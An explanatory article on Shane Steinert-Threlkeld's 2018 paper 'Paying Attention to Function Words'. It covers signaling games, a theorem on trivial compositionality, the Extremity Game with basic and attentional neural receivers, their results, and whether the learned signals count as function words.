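# Shane Steinert-Threlkeld's "Paying Attention to Function Words" (2018)

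## Function words and why earlier signaling games lacked them

Natural languages have content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives), which contribute subject matter, and function words (determiners, auxiliaries, conjunctions and the like), which mainly contribute grammatical structure. Shane Steinert-Threlkeld wrote *Paying Attention to Function Words* (2018), a six-page paper for a machine-learning workshop, while at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation. The paper uses a simulation to explore how a language could develop this division. Two neural networks play a cooperative game in which one must signal to the other which object to pick. With one design of the second network, they can develop a code in which one signal names a property, such as size, and the other works like "most" or "least". Steinert-Threlkeld argues that this second signal counts as a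 function word, and that prominent earlier models of how language evolved have no equivalent.

The workshop paper is the short version of a longer work. On 4 November 2018 Steinert-Threlkeld gave a talk, "Functional Vocabulary and Context-Dependence", in the symposium *Evolutionary Explanations of Compositional Communication* at the Philosophy of Science Association's meeting in Seattle. The text behind the talk, *Function Words and Context Variability* (2018), already included a mathematical result about why the earlier models fell short. The workshop paper followed on 8 December, at the Emergent Communication workshop of the NeurIPS conference in Montreal. Steinert-Threlkeld posted it on the preprint server arXiv in September 2019, so it may appear under either year. The journal *Philosophy of Science* had accepted a revised version of the longer text by the end of 2019 and published it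 in December 2020 as *Toward the Emergence of Nontrivial Compositionality*. Most of the theory is in the journal version. The workshop paper gives only a rough statement of the mathematical result, without the definitions or the proof.

### What function words do

Both versions of the paper begin with the first stanza of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's 1871 nonsense poem. Carroll invented many of the content words but kept the English function words, so any English speaker can parse "the slithy toves did gyre and gimble in the wabe" without knowing what a tove is. "The" marks the start of a noun phrase, "did" puts the event in the past and marks "gyre" as a verb, and "and" makes "gimble" a second verb. This structure lets a reader say what the toves did and makes the line feel almost meaningful. If the nouns and verbs were real and the function words invented, a reader would know what the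 sentence was about but not how its parts fitted together.

Linguists also separate the two kinds by how easily new members can be added. Nouns form an open class because speakers coin new ones all the time. Determiners form a closed class, since a new one is very hard to introduce. The division also applies to parts of words. Tense endings are grammatical, and Steinert-Threlkeld treats the superlative ending "-est" the same way.

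### Signaling games and learning from reward

David Lewis introduced signaling games in his 1969 book *Convention* to explain how signals could acquire meaning without prior agreement. Barrett's *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* (2006) describes the basic form. Nature picks one of several states of the world at random. A sender sees the state and sends one of several terms, which mean nothing at the start. A receiver sees the term but not the state, and chooses an act. Exactly one act fits each state, and both players earn a reward if the receiver chooses it. If the players come to use the terms so that every state leads to the right act, they have reached what Lewis called a signaling system.

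Players can develop a signaling convention with very little intelligence. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two terms, 1 and 2. The sender keeps an urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball marked "1" and one marked "2". The receiver keeps an urn for each term, with one ball for each act. When state A comes up, the sender draws a ball from the A urn and sends the term on it, and the receiver draws an act from the urn for that term. If the act fits the state, both players put their ball back and add another of the same kind. Otherwise, they just put the balls back. After a first success with term 1 in state A, the sender's chance of using term 1 the next time A comes up rises from one half to two thirds. Chance successes like this build on each other until a convention forms. The neural networks in Steinert-Threlkeld's paper use a different learning rule, but it also makes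 rewarded choices more likely.

This kind of learning always ends in perfect signaling when there are two equally likely states, but often does not when there are more. Barrett ran a thousand simulations of each game, each with a million plays, and counted a run as a failure if fewer than 80 percent of plays succeeded. The failure rate was 9.6 percent with three states, 21.9 percent with four and 59.4 percent with eight. The failed runs had got stuck in partial conventions. In the three-state game, the players may use two terms for one state and the third for both of the others. They succeed about two thirds of the time, and neither can do better unless the other also changes.

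### Trivial and non-trivial composition

A Lewis game with single terms has no phrases, and a model needs complex messages to get function words. It also matters how the parts of those messages combine. Under the usual principle of compositionality, the meanings of the parts and the way the speaker combines them determine the meaning of the whole. Human languages satisfy this principle, but so do much poorer systems, so Steinert-Threlkeld distinguishes two kinds of compositionality. A communication system is trivially compositional if a complex expression always means the intersection of what its parts mean. Each part independently rules out some possibilities, and the whole message leaves those that no part rules out. In a non-trivially compositional system, some part modifies another part instead of adding its own condition.

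Two monkey call systems illustrate the difference. Titi monkeys combine two calls, A and B, into sequences. In experiments with model predators, a raptor in the canopy prompted a run of A calls and a cat on the ground prompted a run of B calls. A cat in the canopy prompted one A followed by Bs, and a raptor on the ground prompted several As followed by Bs. Steinert-Threlkeld borrows an analysis from the linguist Philippe Schlenker and colleagues, in which B is true at a moment if something noteworthy is happening, and A is true if there is a serious alert away from the ground. A sequence is true if its first call is true now, its second is true at the next moment, and so on. So "ABB" means "serious non-ground alert now, and something noteworthy at each of the next two moments". A call's position determines which moment it describes, but no call changes what another call means.

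It is less certain whether real Titi monkeys communicate this way. At the same 2018 symposium, Mélissa Berthet and colleagues reported that the sequences carry information that no single call carries, and Steinert-Threlkeld notes that Berthet's group rejects the trivially compositional analysis. The analysis still illustrates the definition, even if it turns out to be wrong about the monkeys.

On the analysis Steinert-Threlkeld adopts, Campbell's monkeys have an eagle alarm, "hok", and a general alarm, "krak", and they can weaken either one by adding the suffix "-oo". "Hok-oo" is true when the caller is alert to a disturbance that would justify "hok" but is not strong compared with others of that kind. "Krak-oo" works the same way.

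What "-oo" contributes depends on the call it attaches to, so it cannot be one more condition, such as "mild". A very distant eagle may be a weak case for the eagle alarm "hok" but still more serious than most things that justify the general alarm "krak". "Hok-oo" is then true of it and "krak-oo" is false. If "-oo" stood for a fixed set of mild disturbances, that set would have to include the distant eagle, since "hok-oo" is true of it. The eagle also justifies "krak", so "krak-oo" would have to be true of it too, but it is false.

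Steinert-Threlkeld argues that any language with function words must be non-trivially compositional. In a trivially compositional system, every expression contributes its own independent meaning to the whole. Function words contribute no content of their own and instead structure the content that other words supply. A word that is true of everything would also add no content, since intersecting with it changes nothing, but it would not be a function word. It would add no structure either, so a listener could drop it without loss.

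Non-trivial composition does not require function words, as an example in the journal version shows. Jakub is a skillful rock climber and also a cook, but it does not follow that he is a skillful cook. If "skillful" named a set of people, it would follow, because Jakub would be in both that set and the set of cooks. "Skillful" therefore combines non-trivially with its noun, yet it is plainly a content word. A toy language whose only phrases were an adjective of this kind plus a noun would be non-trivially compositional and have no function words. An experimenter who finds one signal modifying another has found something that function words require, but still has to argue that the modifying signal is a function word.

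### Three earlier models

Steinert-Threlkeld picks out three well-known models of the evolution of compositional language, from three different fields, and finds only trivial composition in each.

The mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and David Krakauer asked in 1999 when natural selection would favor a language with grammar over one with a separate word for every event. Events in their model are pairs of an object and an action. Stumpf's commentary *Language's place in nature* uses the example of lions and zebras that run or sleep. The language without grammar has a different word for each of the four combinations, while the language with grammar has two nouns and two verbs. The noun specifies the object, the verb specifies the action, and nothing in the language has any other function.

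Barrett (2009) added a second sender to the Lewis game in *The Evolution of Coding in Signaling Games*. There are four states, each sender has only two terms, and neither knows what the other has sent. About three quarters of the runs still approached perfect signaling. In those runs, the two senders came to divide the four states crosswise, as if one reported the row of a two-by-two grid and the other reported the column.

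The third model is closer to present-day machine learning. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) trained neural networks that move about a simulated plane among colored landmarks. Each agent has a private goal, such as getting another agent to go to a landmark or look at it. The agents developed separate symbols for the agent, the action and the landmark, and used them in no fixed order. An agent whose goal was to get the blue agent to the red landmark would emit three symbols, which Mordatch and Abbeel translate as "go to", "red" and "blue agent". Each symbol narrows down the request independently of the others.

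### The theorem

Steinert-Threlkeld traces the common result to three assumptions that the models share:

1. The agents communicate about a fixed set of states.
2. Communication is optimal when the receiver correctly identifies the true state.
3. Messages are sequences of a fixed length, with a fixed set of signals available in each position.

Together these assumptions guarantee trivial composition. Let X be the set of states and M₁, …, Mₙ the sets of signals available in positions 1 to n. The sender is a function f that maps each state to a message made up of one signal from each Mᵢ. The receiver is a function g that maps each message to a state. Communication is optimal when g(f(x)) = x for every state x. The meaning of a signal in position i is the set of states for which the sender uses that signal in that position. The theorem is that if communication is optimal, then for every message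 the sender uses, the intersection of its signals' meanings contains exactly one state, and that state is the one the receiver chooses.

The proof takes four steps.

1. The sender never uses one message for two different states. If f(x) = f(y), then x = g(f(x)) = g(f(y)) = y.
2. Take any message m that the sender uses, and let x be the state for which the sender uses it. Then g(m) = g(f(x)) = x, so the receiver chooses x.
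3. A state y lies in the intersection of the meanings of m's signals just in case the sender's message for y has the same signal as m in every position. But then the message for y simply is m.
4. By the first step, only x has the message m. So the intersection contains x and nothing else, and x is what the receiver chose.

Real agents may choose at random, but f and g are deterministic. Steinert-Threlkeld replies that agents who communicate optimally put all their probability on one choice anyway, so the functions describe them well enough. The theorem doesn't cover agents who communicate badly. If the sender used one message for two states, the intersection would contain both states, but the receiver could pick only one.

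Four states and two binary signals are enough to illustrate the theorem. In *Compositional understanding in signaling games* (2025), David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University London, uses the example of a professor who wears a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. Here are two codes for the four outfits, one orderly and one scrambled.

| State | Orderly code | Scrambled code |
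|---|---|---|
| Red dress | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Blue dress | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Red suit | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Blue suit | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the orderly code, a 1 in first position means "suit", since the sender uses it only for the two suits, and a 0 in second position means "red". The message 1, 0 therefore means the overlap of the suits and the red outfits, which is the red suit. In the scrambled code, a 1 in first position means "blue", but a 0 in second position means "red dress or blue suit", a category for which English has no word. The message 1, 0 still means the overlap of the two categories, which is now the blue suit.

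The scrambled code passes because the theorem requires very little for a signal to have "meaning". The states need no structure, and the signals need not correspond to anything a person would recognize as a concept. Any unambiguous fixed-length code will do, which makes the theorem very general, but the theorem is about how an observer can describe the code, not what happens inside the receiver. Freeborn, building on work by Travis LaCroix and Michael Franke, shows that the receiver in Barrett's kind of game does not combine anything. It has a separate urn for each pair of signals and learns each pair as a unit. If a new signal, say "rouge", replaced the one for "red", a receiver who understood the parts would still know from the other signal that the professor was wearing a dress. Barrett's receiver would not know even that, because it has no experience with the new pair. In Freeborn's simulation,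 it loses almost one bit of information on average after the switch, while a receiver who read the parts separately would lose only half a bit.

Steinert-Threlkeld's conclusion still holds, because a receiver that memorizes whole pairs has no more use for function words than one that intersects meanings. But the theorem shows only that, under the three assumptions, intersection is always enough to describe a perfect code.

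The three models also differ in how well they fit the theorem's assumptions. Barrett's game matches them exactly, at least in the runs that reach perfect signaling. Mordatch and Abbeel's agents emit a stream of symbols over time and may stay silent at any step, so their messages have a fixed length only if silence counts as a symbol. The agents also earn graded rewards for where they end up, rather than being rewarded only for naming the right state. For this system, the theorem is better read as an explanation of the general pattern than as a proof about the trained agents.

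A modeler who wants function words has to drop at least one of the three assumptions. Steinert-Threlkeld's earlier games, in which a sender can prefix a signal that works like negation, drop the fixed-length assumption. So does *On the Evolution of Compositional Language* (Barrett, Cochran and Skyrms 2020), in which each of two senders can choose whether to send anything. Avoiding the theorem does not guarantee non-trivial composition, though. According to Freeborn, when both senders in the 2020 model send a signal, the receiver still just intersects the signals' meanings.

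*Paying Attention to Function Words* keeps the fixed message length and the goal of identifying the right item, but drops the fixed set of states. In its Extremity Game, the agents face a new set of objects every round, and the sender has to single out one of them. The receiver's choice now depends on the objects as well as the message, so no single function from messages to states describes it, and the theorem no longer applies. The sender has too few signals to name every circle. The smallest circle in one round may also be the largest in the next, so a signal that works like "least" cannot stand for any fixed set of circles.

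## How the Extremity Game and its agents work

Each object in the Extremity Game is a list of numbers, one for each gradable property. Steinert-Threlkeld illustrates the game with circles that differ in size and shade. Each property has a scale, which is an ordered set of degrees, and s(o) is the degree of object o on scale s. For example, a circle's degree on the size scale is its radius.

The objects in front of the agents in one round form a context. In the journal version, a context c over a set of scales S is a set of objects in which each object o has either the lowest or the highest degree in c on at least one scale s in S. In symbols, o = argmin s(o′) or o = argmax s(o′), where o′ ranges over the objects in c. So a circle that is middling in both size and shade can't appear.

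A round has four steps:

1. Nature, meaning the program, chooses a context c and a target object o in c.
2. The sender sees c and o, and sends a message m.
3. The receiver sees c and m, and chooses an object o′ from c.
4. Both agents earn the same reward if o′ is the target. Otherwise neither earns anything.

A message is a pair of signals. The first comes from a set M_S, which has as many signals as the game has dimensions. The second comes from a set M_P (P for "polarity"), which always has two. The full message set is M = M_S × M_P, so a game with n dimensions has 2n messages. A game with two dimensions, such as size and shade, has four. The rules don't require the sender to use M_S for dimensions or M_P for polarity.

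### The toy semantics

The message set has this shape because Steinert-Threlkeld modeled it on a common linguistic analysis of gradable adjectives. On that analysis, an adjective is a function from objects to degrees, and a superlative morpheme turns such a function into a description of the objects at one end of the scale. The paper gives a toy version with three entries:

- ⟦size⟧ = λx. s_size(x)
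- ⟦-est⟧ᶜ = λP. λx. x ∈ c and, for all x′ ∈ c, P(x) ⪰ P(x′)
- ⟦least⟧ᶜ = λP. λx. x ∈ c and, for all x′ ∈ c, P(x) ⪯ P(x′)

The double brackets mean "the meaning of", and "λx." means "take an x and return what follows". "Size" takes an object and returns its size. "-est" takes a function P from objects to degrees, such as "size", and then an object x. It returns true if x is in the context c and no object in c has a higher degree than x. "Least" works the same way, except that no object in c can have a lower degree than x. The superscript c marks the two entries that depend on the context.

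Combining "-est" with "size" gives a description true of the largest object in the context. On this semantics, "-est" alone describes no object, because another word must supply the scale.

Two contexts with made-up values show how the same object can need different messages. Higher shade values are darker.

| Context | Object | Size | Shade | Role | Message in the toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
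| First | A | 1.8 | 0.9 | largest | size + -est |
| First | B | 0.2 | 1.1 | smallest | size + least |
| First | C | 1.0 | 1.7 | darkest | shade + -est |
| First | D | 0.7 | 0.3 | lightest | shade + least |
| Second | B | 0.2 | 1.1 | darkest | shade + -est |
| Second | E | 0.1 | 0.5 | smallest | size + least |
| Second | F | 1.5 | 0.8 | largest | size + -est |
| Second | G | 0.9 | 0.2 | lightest | shade + least |

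B has the same size and shade in both contexts. In the first, it is the smallest circle. In the second, E is smaller, but the darker circle C is gone, so B is the darkest. A sender who always used "size + least" for B would lead the receiver to E in the second context.

### One role per object

In the experiments, a context with n dimensions always has 2n objects. It also has 2n roles, since each dimension has a lowest and a highest place. If there are no ties, exactly one object fills each role. By definition, every object in a context also fills at least one role. Since there are as many objects as roles, each object then fills exactly one, and one message per role is just enough to single out every object.

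Lan, Chemla and Steinert-Threlkeld (2020), in *On the Spontaneous Emergence of Discrete and Compositional Signals*, describe the same game in terms of functions. The sender knows a function, such as "lowest on dimension 1", that picks one object out of any context, and must get the receiver to apply it. They call contexts "strict" when functions and objects match one to one. They also try looser contexts, in which an object may match several functions or none.

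Strict contexts are rare among random sets of objects. According to the appendix to the workshop paper, the program draws each value at random between 0 and 2, in steps of 0.1, and then subtracts 1 to center the values on zero. If it drew four objects this way with no further check, the two size extremes would be a random pair of the four, and so would the two shade extremes. Ignoring ties, the two pairs would share no object only one time in six. With three dimensions and six objects, the chance of three separate pairs is 2/75, or under 3 percent. The program must therefore filter its draws or construct the contexts some other way, but Steinert-Threlkeld does not explain which it does or how it avoids ties.

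The strict definition makes the agents' task easier because every dimension is useful in every context. They never have to discover that a property such as shade is irrelevant to picking out objects.

### The sender and the two receivers

All the agents are small feedforward networks, in which numbers pass through layers from input to output. They have no loops and no memory of earlier rounds, although Freeborn calls them recurrent. At the end of every network, batch normalization rescales the scores to keep them in a steady range during training. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, and the program samples a choice from them.

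The sender receives every value of every object, with the target always first. These 2n² numbers, or eight with two dimensions, pass through two hidden layers of 64 units each. The second layer feeds two output layers, one with a score for each signal in M_S and one with a score for each of the two signals in M_P. The program samples one signal from each output layer.

The receiver gets the objects in a different random order. Otherwise it could win every round by picking the first one.

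The Basic Receiver takes in the whole context and both signals at once. Each signal is a row of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the signal. The input passes through three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units to an output layer with one score per object.

The Attentional Receiver chooses an object in two stages. The first stage takes in the whole context and the signal from M_S. It has one hidden layer of 64 units and one output per dimension, and the program samples a dimension from the resulting probabilities. The second stage takes in the objects' values on that dimension and the signal from M_P. It has hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and one output per object.

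| Network | What it sees | Input numbers with two dimensions | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | all values, target first | 8 | one signal from M_S and one from M_P |
| Basic Receiver | all values and both signals | 12 | an object |
| Attentional Receiver, first stage | all values and the M_S signal | 10 | a dimension |
| Attentional Receiver, second stage | values on one dimension and the M_P signal | 6 | an object |

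Machine-learning researchers call this kind of filter hard attention because it selects one part of the input and discards the rest. Soft attention would pass on a weighted mixture of all the parts. Suppose the first stage picks size in the first context above, and the objects arrive in alphabetical order. The second stage then receives 1.8, 0.2, 1.0 and 0.7, plus the polarity signal, but no shade values and no label identifying the four numbers as sizes.

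Steinert-Threlkeld defends the filter as a model of perception. People can naturally look at a set of circles and attend only to their sizes or only to their shades, and the journal version cites psychological studies finding that human visual attention is sensitive to dimensions such as color. Those studies support letting the receiver focus on one dimension. They don't provide evidence about the other part of the design, which sends one signal to the stage that picks the dimension and the other signal to the stage that picks the object.

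### How the agents learn

The networks learn by REINFORCE, a family of learning rules that Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, presented for networks that make random choices. The basic procedure is:

1. The network computes its probabilities and samples a choice.
2. The round ends, and the network receives a reward r.
3. For each weight w in the network, the algorithm works out how a small increase in w would have changed the log-probability of the choice just made. Williams calls this quantity the weight's characteristic eligibility, e.
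4. The algorithm changes the weight by Δw = α(r − b)e, where α is the learning rate and b is a baseline, such as the average of recent rewards.

Williams's simplest case has a single unit that outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of zero and a suitable learning rate, the update rule becomes Δp = ρr(y − p), where r is the reward, y is the output, and ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. For example, if p = 0.4, ρ = 0.1, and the unit outputs 1 and receives a reward of 1, p rises by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, to 0.46. If the reward is 0, p stays at 0.4.

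Steinert-Threlkeld does not mention a baseline. If there was none, and the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, the agents learned only from their successes, as the players with urns do in the basic Lewis game. Unsuccessful choices would then have become rarer only because successful ones became more probable.

Williams proved that the average weight change under such a rule never points in a direction that lowers expected reward. The proof doesn't guarantee that learning reaches the best possible code, and agents can still get stuck in a partial convention, as they did in Barrett's games with three or more states.

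The agents aren't told which part of a failed round went wrong. A round with the Attentional Receiver has four sampled choices: the sender's two signals, the dimension and the object. The same final reward determines the update for all four. If the first stage picks the wrong dimension and the second stage picks the target by luck, the update strengthens the wrong dimension too. Better choices receive more reward than worse ones only over many rounds.

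The program updated the weights after every batch of 64 rounds, using Adam, a standard method that adjusts the step size for each weight, with a learning rate of 0.0005. Training lasted longer for the harder games:

| Dimensions | Objects | Messages | Batches | Training rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5,000 | 320,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 20,000 | 1,280,000 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 50,000 | 3,200,000 |

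Steinert-Threlkeld ran ten trials for each combination of receiver type and number of dimensions, producing sixty trained pairs of agents. After training, each pair played 5,000 new games. The program recorded the signals, the receiver's choice, whether it was correct, and the target's true dimension and polarity. With one dimension, the test games must have been largely the same as those in training, because two objects with about twenty possible values each make fewer than 400 ordered pairs, and the agents had already played 320,000 rounds. With two dimensions, there are billions of possible contexts, so success on the test games requires a code that generalizes.

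### How attention restricts the code

The agents can succeed at the game with many different codes. If a code must use the same message for a role in every context, there are 24 ways to match the four roles with the four messages when there are two dimensions. Only four of these have the structure of the toy semantics, with one position for dimension and the other for polarity, because there are two ways to assign the M_S signals to size and shade and two ways to assign the M_P signals to "lowest" and "highest". With three dimensions, 12 of the 720 codes have this structure. The Basic Receiver receives all its inputs at once, so their layout doesn't favor these codes over the others.

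The Attentional Receiver is much more restricted. Suppose a pair of agents plays almost perfectly, so their choices are nearly deterministic. Once the first stage has picked a dimension, the second stage receives only that dimension's column of values and one of two polarity signals, so it can choose at most two different objects, one for each signal. With n dimensions, the receiver can therefore choose at most 2n different objects. Since any of the 2n objects may be the target, each column must allow the receiver to choose two objects, and no two columns can share one.

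This means the receiver has to use all n columns. The first stage receives only the M_S part of the message, and M_S has only n signals. So within any context, each M_S signal has to send the receiver to a different dimension.

The second stage also needs a rule for choosing two objects from a column. Choosing the lowest and the highest always works, because no object is extreme on two dimensions. With three dimensions, it is the only rule that always works. If a rule sometimes chose a value in the middle of the column, such as the third lowest of six, it could choose the same object twice. In some contexts, an object that is extreme on the third dimension is third lowest in both size and shade. The rule would then choose that object from both columns, and the receiver could not reach all of the others.

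Finally, the polarity signals have to work the same way for every dimension. The second stage receives no information about whether its values are sizes or shades, and the program draws both from the same range. Suppose a sender used one signal for "smallest" and "darkest" and the other for "largest" and "lightest". If the second stage took the first signal to mean "lowest", it would find every size target and miss every shade target.

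The first of two loopholes is that, with only two dimensions, the second stage could choose the two middle values instead of the extremes. In the first context above, the middle two shades belong to A and B, which are the largest and smallest circles, and the middle two sizes belong to C and D. A sender could direct the receiver to the dimension on which the target is *not* extreme and use the polarity signal to distinguish second lowest from second highest. This code would work perfectly without any signal for "most" or "least".

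The other loophole exists whenever there is more than one dimension. The first stage receives the whole context, so an M_S signal could mean "size" in some contexts and "shade" in others, as long as the sender followed the same rule. The polarity signals could likewise swap meanings depending on the values in the column. Both agents would have to learn a matching set of exceptions, and they would gain nothing from it. Training seems unlikely to produce either loophole, but because both are possible, the design only *nearly* forces the division of labor.

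Steinert-Threlkeld acknowledges much of this in the conclusion of the journal version, which lists the syntactic roles of the two signals among the assumptions built into the model. In these roles, signals from M_P can act on those from M_S. Steinert-Threlkeld writes that in a more general model, the signals could come to specialize in these roles by themselves.

Freeborn considers a similar worry about the receivers in *Compositional understanding in signaling games*, which learn from the separate parts of a message. The worry is that their structure may "hard-wire" the solution. Freeborn replies that they have more structure only because they are more general learners, which could also learn to combine signals in other ways, such as "either A or B". That defense doesn't work for the Attentional Receiver, which is less general than the Basic Receiver and can succeed consistently only with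 a code that fits its two stages.

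## What the agents learned and whether it amounts to function words

Adding attention to the receiver changed the code the agents learned but did not make them better at the game. Pairs with a Basic Receiver did slightly better at every number of dimensions. This table gives the mean success rates Steinert-Threlkeld reports for the 5,000 test games, with the standard deviation across the ten trials in brackets.

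| Dimensions | Chance | Basic Receiver | Attentional Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.975 (0.006) | 0.959 (0.005) |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.985 (0.003) | 0.964 (0.005) |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.731 (0.062) | 0.697 (0.144) |

With one or two dimensions, both kinds of pair reliably learned to communicate. The Basic pairs did better by about two percentage points, a small difference but too consistent across trials to be due to chance. The Attentional Receiver samples a dimension as well as an object, so it has one more chance to make an error in each round, which may explain part of the gap. With three dimensions, results varied so much across trials that the gap of 3.4 points could easily be due to chance.

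The one-dimensional game can't test whether the vocabulary divides into two kinds of signal, because M_S then contains only one signal. That signal is part of every message, so all the information is in the polarity signal. Ties may explain why the agents didn't win even this game every time. Two random draws from twenty values match one time in twenty. If the program allowed ties, the agents could only guess in those rounds, and their expected success rate could be no higher than 97.5 percent.

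With three dimensions, both kinds of pair did far better than chance but often settled on poor codes. Steinert-Threlkeld writes that many of the Attentional trials ended near 88 percent, while others did much worse. Given the mean and standard deviation, "many" can't be more than about four of the ten, and the rest must have averaged around 60 percent. A pair can end up near that level by using the same M_S signal for two of the three dimensions. It then has only four working messages for six objects and can win at most two thirds of its games.

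### The Basic Receiver's code

Steinert-Threlkeld examined the codes behind these scores and found that the Basic pairs did not use either signal as a function word. In both the two- and three-dimensional games, their codes were what the paper calls "maximally" separating. For any dimension, the sender's message for a target that is lowest on it in its context differs in both positions from the message for a target that is highest on it, whether in the same context or another.

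Here is a two-dimensional code that fits this description. The M_S signals are a and b, and the M_P signals are x and y.

| Role of the target | M_S signal | M_P signal |
|---|---|---|
| smallest | a | x |
| largest | b | y |
| lightest | b | x |
| darkest | a | y |

The M_P signal tracks polarity, since x always means "lowest" and y always means "highest", but the M_S signal doesn't track dimension. The sender uses a for both the smallest and the darkest circle, so a alone doesn't determine whether the relevant dimension is size or shade. It picks out size when combined with x and shade when combined with y. The signal a therefore has no content of its own, such as "size", for x to modify.

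Eight of the 24 possible codes are maximally separating. In four of them, as here, the M_P signal tracks polarity. In the other four, the M_S signal tracks polarity and the M_P signal mixes dimension and polarity. If each of the ten two-dimensional pairs had settled on one of the 24 codes at random, all ten would have ended up with maximally separating codes only about once in 59,000 experiments. Something in the game or the networks must make these codes more likely.

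Steinert-Threlkeld's tentative explanation is that, on average, the lowest and highest objects on the same dimension are farther apart than other pairs of objects when all their properties are counted. In the first example context above, with size and shade as coordinates, the largest and smallest circles are 1.61 apart and the darkest and lightest are 1.43 apart. The other four pairs are between 0.94 and 1.25 apart. The sender may be using the most different messages for the most different targets, which would help the receiver tell them apart. This is plausible, but Steinert-Threlkeld reports no test of it.

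### The Attentional Receiver's code

The Attentional pairs used the two signals differently. Steinert-Threlkeld plots how often the sender used each signal for each dimension and each polarity, in one trial with two dimensions and one with three. In both trials, the sender reliably used each M_S signal for one dimension and each M_P signal for one polarity. The sender was the same kind of network in both conditions, so the change in its code must come from the receiver it trained with.

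*Emergent Communication with Attention* (2023) reports a related effect in a game with images, where adding attention to the speaker, the listener or both led to more compositional codes. That result concerns compositionality in general, not function words.

Steinert-Threlkeld's case for function words is short. The M_S signal supplies some content, namely a dimension, and the M_P signal indicates to the receiver whether the target has the lowest or the highest degree on that dimension. The M_P signal therefore modifies the M_S signal, as "least" modifies "size" in the toy semantics, and "can be interpreted" as a function word.

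The example of "skillful" showed that modifying another word is not enough to make something a function word. The M_P signal is a better candidate because it also works the same way with every dimension, names no property of the objects, and does the job of the superlative ending "-est", which is grammatical. But the game has nothing like the difference between open and closed classes. The experimenter fixed the size of both sets of signals, so the agents can't coin new ones of either kind. In the three-dimensional game, the "content" vocabulary has three members and the "function" vocabulary has two.

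### Modification or intersection

The argument also requires that the M_P signal really modifies the M_S signal. The contexts in the experiment make this hard to establish. Since each object fills exactly one role, it is possible to give both signals independent meanings:

- "Size" is true of an object if it is either the smallest or the largest in its context.
- "Least" is true of an object if it is lowest on the dimension on which it is extreme.

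In the first example context, "size" is then true of A and B, and "least" is true of B and D. Only B is in both sets, and B is the smallest circle. In the second context, "size" is true of E and F, and "least" is true of E and G. Only E is in both sets, and it is again the smallest circle. Every message works this way, so the code fits the definition of trivial composition after all.

These meanings depend on the context, but that does not rule them out as meanings. In the trivially compositional analysis of Titi monkey calls, a call's meaning also depends on the moment it describes.

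The theorem about trivial composition leads to the same conclusion. The objects in the Extremity Game change every round, but the set of roles stays the same. If we treat the roles as the states, a pair of agents that communicates perfectly and uses the same message for a role in every context meets all three of the theorem's assumptions, so intersection is enough to describe the pair's code.

This is also true of the Basic Receiver's code. In the example above, a means "smallest or darkest", x means "smallest or lightest", and the overlap is "smallest". So the intersection test cannot distinguish the code that supposedly has function words from the one that does not.

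Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, classify codes differently, starting from a fixed list of basic concepts, such as particular colors and shapes. They count a code with one symbol for each concept as trivially compositional, and an "entangled" code, in which each symbol depends on both color and shape, as non-trivial. If the basic concepts in the Extremity Game are the dimensions and the two polarities, the Attentional pairs' code has the same form as their trivial example, while the Basic pairs' code is partly entangled. A plot of which signal goes with which concept therefore can't show that one signal modifies another, because a plot for "blue circle" would look the same.

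The difference matters because a message that only intersects two meanings need not be a phrase. *Pyow-Hack*, a paper on ordered signals, gives the example of two people who each wear red or blue to tell a third which materials and tools to bring. An observer could equally treat the two colors as two separate statements or as one message with two parts. On the intersection reading, "size" and "least" are also two separate statements about the target.

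The best reply comes from how the Attentional Receiver's two stages reach a choice. In the first example context, D is the lightest circle, so the independent meaning of "least" is true of it. But when the first stage picks size, the second stage receives only the four sizes and has no information about D's extreme shade. The second stage finds the lowest value on the dimension it is given, just as in the toy semantics, and never computes which objects the word "least" is true of by itself.

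This reply supports the modification reading, but it relies less on anything the agents learned than on the signals' built-in roles, which Steinert-Threlkeld acknowledges.

An object with two roles would separate the readings by behavior alone. Consider these four circles:

| Object | Size | Shade | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1.9 | 0.1 | largest and lightest |
| J | 0.3 | 0.8 | smallest |
| K | 1.1 | 1.6 | darkest |
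| L | 0.9 | 1.0 | none |

L breaks the game's definition of a context, but the trained two-dimensional networks need four objects as input.

The messages in the toy language cannot work by intersection, whatever independent meanings the signals have. "Size + -est" is true of H because it is the largest circle, and "shade + least" is true of H because it is the lightest. If a message were true of a circle exactly when both of its signals were, all four signals would be true of H, and so would "size + least", which is supposed to mean "smallest". If "least" modifies "size" instead, the message is true only of J.

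The argument has the same form as the one about Jakub, the skillful climber who also cooks. In the 2018 experiment, no object could be extreme on both size and shade, so the agents never faced this situation. Lan and colleagues later used contexts in which an object could be extreme on both.

An Attentional Receiver would probably choose J, because its second stage would receive only the sizes and J's is the lowest. The test would be more informative for a receiver that sees all the properties at once, because its choice would be less predictable.

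### Parts or wholes

Both readings assume that the receiver uses the parts of a message. Freeborn's "rouge" example showed that the receiver in Barrett's game doesn't. LaCroix's *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals* (2025) sets out the argument behind that example, and the argument applies to standard signaling games in general.

LaCroix measures the information that a message carries about an act as log₂(p(act | message) / p(act)). If the professor's four outfits are equally likely, "red" and "dress" together raise the probability of the right act from 1/4 to 1, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Once "rouge" has replaced "red", the receiver gets "rouge" and "dress":

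- A receiver that understands "dress" can still rule out both suits. The probability of each dress rises from 1/4 to 1/2, so the message carries 1 bit.
- A receiver that learned only whole pairs has never had this pair before. Each outfit keeps its probability of 1/4, and the message carries no information.

The new signal appears in half of all rounds, which is why the average losses are half a bit and one bit.

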